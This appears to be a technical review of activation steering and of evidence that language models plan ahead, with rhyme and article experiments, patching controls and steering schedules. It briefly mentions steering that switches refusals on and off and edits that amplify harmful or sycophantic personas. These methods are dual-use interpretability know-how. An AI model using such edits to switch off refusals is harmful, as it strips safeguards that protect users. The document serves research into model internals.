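# Steering long generations by intervening on planned internal states

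## How a language model writes, and what it means to steer it

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To predict each token, it computes long lists of numbers, which sometimes represent a word it will write several tokens later. Activation steering means changing these numbers while the model runs. A planning point is a token position where these numbers cause something the model writes several tokens later, so changing them there can change a passage before any of it appears.

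Two other tools serve the same purpose. An output filter separately checks the text and blocks, stops or flags it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers that define its calculations.

Researchers have tested edits at planning points mainly on short spans, such as a rhymed line or an article and its noun. In experiments on long texts, they mostly steer at every token. Success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the other.

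### From one token to the next

A model first splits its prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which in the small open model Gemma 3-4B has 2,560 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the result after n layers as a running sum:

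hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector for the token, and A and M are the attention and MLP outputs at each layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this loop writes out a sentence in advance, so if the model has computed anything about the end of a sentence while writing its beginning, the result is in the activations.

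Attention is the only part of the model that connects positions. At each layer, the model multiplies every token's activation by fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. Each token can therefore influence later tokens but not earlier ones.

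The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step. On Gemma 3-4B, each token adds 136 kilobytes to the cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that, in ordinary use, the cache holds no information that can't be recomputed from the text. When they deleted it and recomputed everything, six models wrote the same 30 tokens, with each model always choosing its most probable token. But after someone edits an activation, the cache can hold keys and values that the model would not produce by processing the same text without the edit.

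### The edit itself

Most steering uses one of two formulas, both of which Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. Let h be an activation and v a steering vector, that is, a direction that stands for some property of the output. Addition strengthens the property, or weakens it if α is negative:

h′ = h + αv

Removal takes out whatever part of h lies along v, where v has length one:

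h′ = h − v vᵀh

The dot product vᵀh is a single number that measures how far h extends in the direction of v.

Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means, subtracting the model's average activation on examples without the property from its average on examples with it. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the method to 2022 work on a small model, GPT-2, that used positive and negative restaurant reviews. Adding the difference at strength 0.5 or 1.0 left the sentence "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". Steering a favourable review strongly in the opposite direction produced text ending in "taste is bitter taste is bitter", so too much strength can make a sentence incoherent after reversing its meaning.

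Later vectors come from larger sets of examples. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a vector for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) from the difference between 224 short passages about states such as relief and serenity and 224 about states such as dread. They then removed the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most, since those were unlikely to be related to valence.

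Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two cheerful passages give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two gloomy ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). If the model reaches a token where h = (2, 1), the reading along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

- Addition with α = 5 gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and the reading rises to 7.
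- Removal gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the reading falls to 0.

Both edits leave (0.8, −0.6), the part of h at right angles to v, unchanged. Addition shifts h by the same amount whatever h is, while removal subtracts h's component along v, so the size of the shift depends on h.

### What a probe, a patch and an edit can prove

To compute a difference of means, a researcher must first choose a property to look for. Finding out what else an activation represents is harder, because its individual entries tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to break activations down into features, which are directions that each tend to stand for one concept. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a kind of network called a transcoder, which predicts one MLP's output from its input through a long intermediate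 vector whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more probable. On the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", features for *accountant* are active in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before it writes "an", which is one piece of evidence that models plan.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task needs no planning. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how far a probe's features affect the output of a model that answered True or False to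 factual statements. They split a truth probe into features and deleted these in groups. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. On statements not used to choose the features, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

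Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the copied activation carried information that later computation relied on. Probing and patching work well in sequence. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes how Jenner and colleagues used a probe on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to read the best move several turns ahead, then used patching to show that the engine's output depended on that representation in some positions.

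A successful steering edit shows that moving activations along v is enough to change the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it does not show that the model relies on v without intervention, or that v is the only direction that matters. Barez and colleagues make the second point about refusal, where a direction that turns refusals on and off may be one of several structures behind them. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may not reflect its ordinary computation. Evidence that a model had planned a word should therefore include a patch or a deletion at natural strength as well as a successful steering edit.

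### Two routes to later text

Editing an activation at one token can change the next token. It can also affect later text in two ways. The edited activation produces altered keys and values, which the model reads from the cache when it processes later tokens. And if the edit changes which token the model writes, the model continues from that different text.

A single edit can affect text the model generates much later. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt. In one example, the reply to a request for drug-synthesis instructions opened with "Sorry" and continued as a refusal. In other tests, the edit set the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the edit affects later text through the cache or through the words already generated.

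Berg and Kaiser separated the effect of steering through the words a model writes from its effect through the cache. Their models wrote six passages about each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", with valence steering on for one place and off for the other. The researchers then turned steering off, had the model name the zone in which to continue, and compared the probabilities of the two names. To measure the effect of the words alone, they fed the finished transcript through the model again without steering. The more positive the steering had been, the more probable the steered zone's name still was, so the words accounted for part of the effect. Using the original cache with the same words shifted the probabilities further. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the passages unsteered, and the researchers steered only while it reprocessed them to build the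 cache. The shift remained, and it was robust in five of the seven models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses the same method, injecting a concept while the model builds the cache and removing it before asking the model whether anything had been injected.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) found that edits had almost no effect through the cache in a different setting, where they discouraged a small reasoning model from doubting its own work and acted only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model with and without the edits. For tokens directly after an edited break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

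The two results are compatible. Vitenko edited about one token in a hundred and looked at everything that followed, while Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages and then asked a question about them. Berg and Kaiser also found larger effects when they steered more often or more strongly. The cache probably matters most when many positions are edited and the later text has to draw on them. When edits are sparse in a long text, they more likely affect later text through the words the model has written.

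### A thermostat for text

Because each word a language model writes becomes part of its input, steering a long text resembles regulating a process over time, and several research groups have adopted terms from control theory. In a heated room, for example, the temperature is the state, the thermometer is the sensor, and the heater is the actuator. The setpoint is the desired temperature, say 20 degrees, and the error is the setpoint minus the current reading. Control is open-loop if the heater runs on a timer regardless of the temperature, and closed-loop if a thermostat adjusts the heating based on the reading.

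In a proportional response, the heating equals the error times a number called the gain. This leaves a shortfall. Suppose the unheated room would settle at 10 degrees and each unit of heating raises that level by one degree. With a gain of 3 the room settles at 17.5 degrees, because it takes a lasting error of 2.5 to keep 7.5 units of heating on. A gain of 9 brings it to 19. Raising the gain further shrinks the error without ending it, and if the heater acts with a delay, a high gain makes the temperature overshoot and swing. An integral response adds up past errors, so the heating keeps growing for as long as the room is too cold. (A derivative response, which reacts to how fast the error is changing, comes up with the controllers that use it.)

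| Term | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The text so far, with the cached keys and values behind it |
| Sensor | A probe, or the reading vᵀh |
| Actuator | The steering edit |
| Setpoint | The reading the controller aims for |
| Error | The setpoint minus the current reading |
| Gain | How much steering the controller applies for each unit of error |
| Proportional response | Steering in proportion to the error at the current token |
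| Integral response | Steering that builds up while recent tokens stay off target |
| Open loop | Steering on a fixed schedule, such as the same αv at every token |
| Closed loop | Steering that depends on readings taken during the writing |
| Horizon | How many tokens ahead a state predicts the text, or how many tokens ahead an edit changes it |
| Stability | A disturbance stays bounded or dies out over the following tokens |

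In the two-number example, a controller with a setpoint of 7 would read 2, compute an error of 5 and, at a gain of 0.4, add 2v. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) applies this kind of rule to synthetic speech: the correction is large far from the target, vanishes at the target and changes sign after an overshoot. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers text with a fixed strength α. The error at the current token and a fading average of recent errors instead set the probability that a token is steered at all. This controller updates at each token. Nguyen and colleagues use the same terms for a controller that updates at each layer, so "stable" in their work describes the passage through the network, not the course of a long text.

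The thermostat analogy is weakest at the sensor. A thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat regulates, but vᵀh is only a proxy for a property of the text, so a controller can hold the reading at its setpoint while the writing goes wrong in some way that v does not capture. Eshraghi and colleagues assume that text follows a law about as simple as a room's physics, in which some fraction of the reading carries over from each token to the next and each steered token adds a fixed amount on average. Under that law, stability depends on both the model and the controller. A gain that makes the reading settle quickly in a model where little carries over may make it settle slowly, or not at all, in a model that responds more strongly to each edit.

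## Finding the points where a model has planned ahead

To change a passage before the model writes it, a controller has to edit a position where the model already represents something about that passage. Most of the evidence for such positions comes from rhyming couplets. The first line restricts how the second can end, and several words come before that ending, so researchers can tell whether the model chose the rhyming word early or at the last moment.

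### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known example involves Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace what had made "rabbit" probable. An important part of the computation took place at the newline token between the two lines, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line.

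The trace describes a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the trace by editing the original model. In a suppress-and-inject edit, the researcher turns down the features for the planned word and turns up the features for another. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line changed well before its last word because, without the edit, the "rabbit" features had also made "like" more probable, through features that are active before comparisons.

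A position sweep tested whether the location of an edit mattered by repeating the same edit at one token after another. Each edit suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from a different poem. The edit affected the final word only when it was made at the newline.

Injecting "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes with "light".

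Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not always plan. They present their examples as existence proofs because their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rabbit example into a definition with two conditions. Suppose a model has processed n tokens and its activations represent a word t that it has not yet written.

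- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words before t that prepare for it.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent *Austin* at "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning, in which the planned word shapes the words before it. The carrot couplet does show backward planning, because the model writes "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit".

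A steering edit changes both the final word and the passage leading up to it if the model plans backward as well as forward. If the model only plans forward, the edit changes the final word but leaves it at the end of a sentence written for a different word.

Both conditions are causal, so decoding a future word from an activation doesn't satisfy either. Hanna and Ameisen showed this with an experiment that Dong and colleagues had taken as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four animals would appear. On Meta's open model Llama-3 8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model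 they patched, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually remained.

The result is about one token. The story's first sentence was still in the prompt, so a model could use it to choose the same animal again. The sentences also give little sign of a plan. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar gap in couplets between what probes can decode and what the model uses. They first trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline did far better. They also did better than probes at the first token of the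 second line, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Patching confirmed planning at the newline in only one model, though the probe results alone would suggest that it emerges with scale in all three families they studied.

### One word ahead

The shortest plans cover a single word. In the earlier example about financial records, a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, using five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct, which is easy because "a" is far more common. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

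The researchers then edited the features for the planned noun at the word "is". Setting them to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more probable. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model needs no plan to pick the usual article. Multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help.

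The *accountant* features might still have promoted the word "an" directly, without any planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edit while holding all other features fixed. Boosting the planning features then hurt as often as it helped, so most of their effect must pass through later features that promote "a" or "an".

A second task makes another objection, that a model may store "an accountant" as one unit, less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the correct verb is "is", because one dog remains. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always got this right. Smaller ones wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

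The ability to plan ahead also varies with the task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, Qwen3 models had few planning features, and editing them made little difference. In Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, swapping the planning features of two sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences.

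In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that articles also shifted in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors from pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and added them at the question mark of a question. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" changed the answer and made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent. This is weaker evidence of backward planning than the Qwen3 edits, because each steering vector is a difference of means and so contains everything that differs between the two sets of questions, possibly including a preference for the article itself.

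### The last word or the line break

In couplets, the two likely places for a plan are the last word of the first line and the newline after it. To compare them, Maar and colleagues collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as *-ing* and *-ight*, and used 85 of them to compute steering vectors. They then added a vector at only one token, at 1.5 times its natural size, and let the model write the second line.

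Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only the models worst at rhyming fell well short of their usual rate. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Ma and Rui studied the same question with activation patching. They used pairs of lines that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the lines differ mainly in the rhyme that should follow. Ma and Rui copied activations from one line into the other, at all layers of one token, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the word from the source line. The table shows results for six of their 14 models.

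| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information it held at the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that this information moved there from the last word around layer 30 of 62. Patches at the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of their effect around that layer, which is also about where patches at the newline began to work. The newline patches reached 63% at layer 33, though that figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%).

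Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads, units that each do part of a layer's attention. Patching only the rhyme information that these heads carried from the last word to the newline changed the rhyme 57% of the time, about nine-tenths of the effect of the best single-layer patch. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching at the comma between the word and the newline.

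A successful intervention at the last word of the first line is harder to interpret. In the first layers, the activation at "fright" represents little more than the word itself, so replacing it with the activation for "fear" is close to changing the prompt. A model that improvises would also respond, because it could use the first line's sound to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line.

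Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism of this kind in the larger Qwen3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward. When they turned these features strongly negative, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets it had previously rhymed correctly.

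A newline has no sound of its own, so if a model uses rhyme information from that position, an earlier computation must have moved it there. This makes the newline better evidence of preparation than the last word of the first line, although patching in Gemma-3-27B shows only that the newline carries information about the rhyming sound. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words at the newline but, as Maar and colleagues point out, did not analyse the last word of the first line. It is therefore unclear how much Claude also relied on that word.

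A model may also use both the last word and the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to either one, the model still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both. An edit at the newline therefore competes with information from the last word, which may be why steering at the newline was slightly less effective.

In smaller models, the newline seems to play no part. Jacopin (2026) ran suppress-and-inject sweeps on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* and at first reported that they replicated the result for Claude. A corrected version from July 2026 withdraws part of that claim. The intervention works at the last token of the prompt, and the newline had no causal effect in further tests.

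One prompt was a four-line verse that stopped after "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyme. Injecting "around" at the last token raised the word's probability to 46%, while injecting it at any earlier token left the probability at about one in 20 million. With the correction, the edited state was right next to the word it changed, so the result does not count as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires k to be greater than 1. A feature that promotes a word can be expected to act most strongly just before that word, whether or not the model planned it.

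Most of Jacopin's injections were also weak. In one set of 136 injections on Gemma-2-2B, 70% had their largest effect at the last token, but only nine raised the injected word's probability to 10% or more. In 98 cases, that probability stayed below one in a million.

### The words in between

An edit may change the rhyme without making the rest of the line lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 985 first lines. At the end of each line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added those for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their original strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The larger model rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets without steering, so the 40% rate is fairly strong evidence of forward planning.

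The evidence for backward planning was weaker. Steering changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling would. To see whether the new words helped the model reach the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them while still steering it. It reached the rhyme about equally often from either version.

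Maar and colleagues used a different test and got a more positive result. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the rest of the second line could indicate the rhyme. All the models they tested still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to the old one. For example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" leads naturally to "light".

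The results differ partly because the tests were different. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and it may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme from almost any line. That could have hidden a small contribution from the line's words. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so they could detect such a contribution. However, a result above chance does not mean that the model shaped the whole line.

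Other findings suggest that the preparation mostly happens shortly before the word it affects. In four couplets by Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the steered line diverged. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the next word only towards the end of the second line. In some Qwen3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted a particular word slightly early, such as one for *night* that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

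They then tried these features in prose, using 100 fragments of children's stories. The model normally continued one story with "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the *night* feature turned up, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". A successful output had to contain the target word, stay coherent and adapt the preceding words to fit. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs did all three. Turning the feature up too far made the model write the word where it did not fit, or write only that word.

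In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning if it promotes a future word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one later token before the planned word, and makes the planned word disappear. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, they consider the model to be improvising.

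Under this definition, Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymed, but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word.

When writing code, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planned case, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active 11 tokens before the model wrote the digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early without writing the digit, and the program failed its test.

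Some cases were ambiguous because the edit damaged the text. In one, suppressing a feature turned the program into repetitions of "the". The future token disappeared along with the rest of the program, so Nainani and colleagues did not count this as planning. But their definition does not require a comparison with random directions, so milder damage could still be mistaken for evidence of a plan. They also note that some features met both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promoted most was related to the task.

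The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks and 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many cases, but sometimes towards the wrong token. On one task, it had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong formula's features led it to the correct answer. An edit at a planning point can therefore work just by removing a competing plan.

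### Plans the researcher puts there

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards, while Ma and Rui find a planning point in only one of 14 models. Much of this conflict arises because Maar and colleagues count use of the last word of the first line as planning, while Ma and Rui count only use of the newline. Both groups find that nearly all models use the last word, and that Gemma-3-27B also uses the newline.

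Steering and patching could also have given conflicting results, because a steering vector can supply a plan that the model does not naturally keep at that position. Patching is closer to natural use. It inserts a state that the model itself produced at the same position in another text, so it should have no effect if the model keeps no usable plan there. If steering worked where patching failed, that would suggest that the researcher had supplied the plan.

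As a check, Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors, and the two methods agreed. Steering at the newline in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, but it had no measurable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The rhyme can be decoded at the newline in both of those models, but the information there doesn't seem to affect later tokens.

Their vectors were differences between newline activations, so they contained only what the model already represented at that position. Features taken from elsewhere can add information that the model did not represent there. Lindsey and colleagues took their "green" feature from another poem. Their injections succeeded in 70% of cases, although they found planned words in only about half of the poems. If the two sets of poems were similar, some injections worked where no natural plan was visible.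 The injections show that a plan present at the newline can affect how the line ends. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence that the model was already using a plan, because the researchers only removed a feature.

Patching does not fully settle the question, because it also inserts a state from outside. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the rhyme at the newline might affect the output only when someone inserts it there. Blocking attention is a useful further check because it inserts nothing. Gemma-3-27B could still rhyme when it could not attend to the newline, but it produced the best-prepared lines only when it could attend to both positions.

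A failed edit can also mislead. Jacopin tried six methods on the rhymes of Gemma-2-2B, including steering vectors and patching, and none made the target word the model's first choice. According to the later analysis, the tests failed because the measure ignored large rises in probability that stopped short of first place, and because the edits did not suppress the natural rhyme. The position may also have mattered, since Jacopin edited the last prompt token, while Maar and colleagues succeeded by editing the end of the preceding line.

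Whether an edit appears to work can also depend on its strength, and the effect of strength differed between facts and rhymes. When Jacopin pushed an activation from France towards Germany, a large enough edit could change "Paris" to "Berlin". If the push was less than about 1.2 times the distance between the two activations, the next one or two layers cancelled most of it. Rhyme edits had no such threshold. Attention to the edited position shifted roughly in proportion to the edit's strength and levelled off at about 15 times the basic setting.

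The comparison is rough because Jacopin measured the edit's survival in one case and the shift in attention in the other, and attention can shift without changing the word. Still, it means one weak edit is a poor test of whether a model uses a position, and the right edit strength may depend on the kind of content.

### Establishing a planning point

Together, the six studies suggest a procedure with five steps.

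1. Decode the later word or property from the activations at each candidate position, with a probe or with features. Compare the result with a guess based on word frequencies and with probes at neighbouring tokens. This step only narrows the search, since the newlines of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B pass it.

2. Patch each candidate with activations from a text that leads to a different word but is otherwise as similar as possible, as with "fright" and "fear". Count how often the other text's word or rhyme appears, because a damaged model also changes its output. If the candidate is itself a word that restricts the answer, check the later layers separately, since a patch in the first layers may amount to changing the prompt.

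3. Repeat the edit at every token up to the one just before the target. A planning point should affect the target from several tokens away, while most of its neighbours do not. If only the last token works, the experiment has shown how to change the next word.

4. Check the words in between. Remove the target and the earlier text that called for it, then see whether the remaining words still lead to the target. A person or a second model should also judge whether the passage is coherent. Without this step, a successful edit is evidence of forward planning only.

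5. Repeat the edit with random directions or features of the same size, and with activations from unrelated text. Ma and Rui patched in activations from a sentence about the weather and got almost none of the target rhymes. If such edits work as well as the intended one, the position may simply be sensitive to disturbance.

Among the open models, the evidence for planning is strongest at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, if Ma and Rui's patches and controls are taken together with Maar and colleagues' tests of the words between the newline and the rhyme. The planning there spans about eight tokens. In English prose, the same studies show planning only as far as the next word or a short phrase.

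## Making the edit: direction, strength and duration

To edit a planning point, a researcher chooses a direction, a layer, one or more token positions, a strength, and how long to keep steering. These choices depend on one another. A strength that works at one token can ruin the text if applied at every token, and a layer that suits one position may be too early for another.

### Direction and layer

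The direction is usually a difference of means or a single feature. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) compared the two on Google's Gemma-2 models and found that neither was better on every task. The difference of means got the 9-billion-parameter model to answer in JSON 98% of the time, compared with 44% for the best feature. The feature did better at producing text in capitals, with 82% compared with 66%.

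When the task was to include a particular word, Xie found no feature to steer with. The ten most active features at the end of the prompt were almost the same with and without the instruction. This suggests that steering a model to use a chosen word in ordinary prose may be hard, although a suitable feature may have been active at another token, or too weak to reach the top ten.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found practically no correlation (r = −0.045) across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples lie and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. More examples did help. For a vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

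If the text already follows a pattern, the edit may also need to remove the old pattern's direction. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, compares adding the new direction alone with adding it after removing the activation's component along the old direction. The second method is the same idea as a suppress-and-inject edit.

Many researchers choose the layer by rule of thumb. Vitenko edits about 70% of the way through the model, and Xie about 80%. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each layer by using its steering vector to classify the examples the vector came from. It steers only at layers where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.7. But this classifier is only a probe, so it cannot show where the model uses the information.

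Patching is a better guide to which layer to use at a planning point. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information reaches the newline only around layer 30, so a vector taken from the newline at layer 10 would contain almost nothing about the rhyme.

An edit can also target only part of a layer. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, such as humorous and sycophantic. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. In each model, three attention heads in a single layer contributed most to all the personas. The researchers then compared edits to these heads with edits to the residual stream, which also contains much unrelated information.

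With coherence at 80 or above, editing the heads in Qwen2.5-7B achieved an average humour score of up to 60.7, compared with 17.8 for editing the residual stream at the end of the layer. Editing the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. Most of the exceptions came from amplifying harmful personas in Llama.

### One token, every token or a fading push

The three basic schedules differ in what they leave in the cache for later tokens. An edit changes a token's keys and values only in layers above the edited one, but those changes stay in the cache until the software clears it.

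| Schedule | Strength | Left in the cache | Left in the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | α at one token, then zero | Altered keys and values at one position | Any word that changes because of the edit, and what follows from it |
| Constant | α at every token | Altered keys and values at every steered position | A text in which the model chose every word under steering |
| Decaying | Large at first, then close to zero | Strong changes at the first few positions, weak ones later | Mainly a different opening, which the model then continues |

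Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason why a one-time edit might be enough. Adding a word to the prompt adds one more value to the average that an attention head computes. Under a mild condition on the head's matrices, a shift to an existing token's activation can change its key and value so that the head's output is exactly what it would be with the extra word in the prompt.

The result covers one head at one layer, with the rest of the context fixed. The same shift works for a set of other later tokens, and for tokens outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. Matching a longer prompt is harder because each added word can add constraints.

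In the paper's experiments on four models and five tasks, steering only a short span starting at the last prompt token often kept much of the control that constant steering gives and damaged general abilities less. Sometimes steering one token was enough. These results are better evidence for one-time edits than the theorem, which does not cover a whole model.

The safe steering strength depends on which tokens are edited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets a separate maximum for each choice of tokens, because the text breaks down at different strengths. On Gemma, the maximum was 3 for all prompt and output tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token alone or all output tokens. Because those last two choices had the same maximum, the number of edited tokens cannot be the only factor.

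Constant steering at high strength tends to produce repetition. In Xie's tests on arithmetic word problems, it made Gemma-2-2B write "Since Since Since". Xie therefore reduced the strength at each step t:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. Xie also rescales each steered activation to its original length, so a large α changes only its direction.

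With this schedule, Gemma-2-9B solved 52% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 22% without steering and 70% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Slower decay (k = 1 or 2) did worse. The study's main results are the best scores from this comparison of decay rates, so part of the advantage may come from choosing the rate that happened to suit each test.

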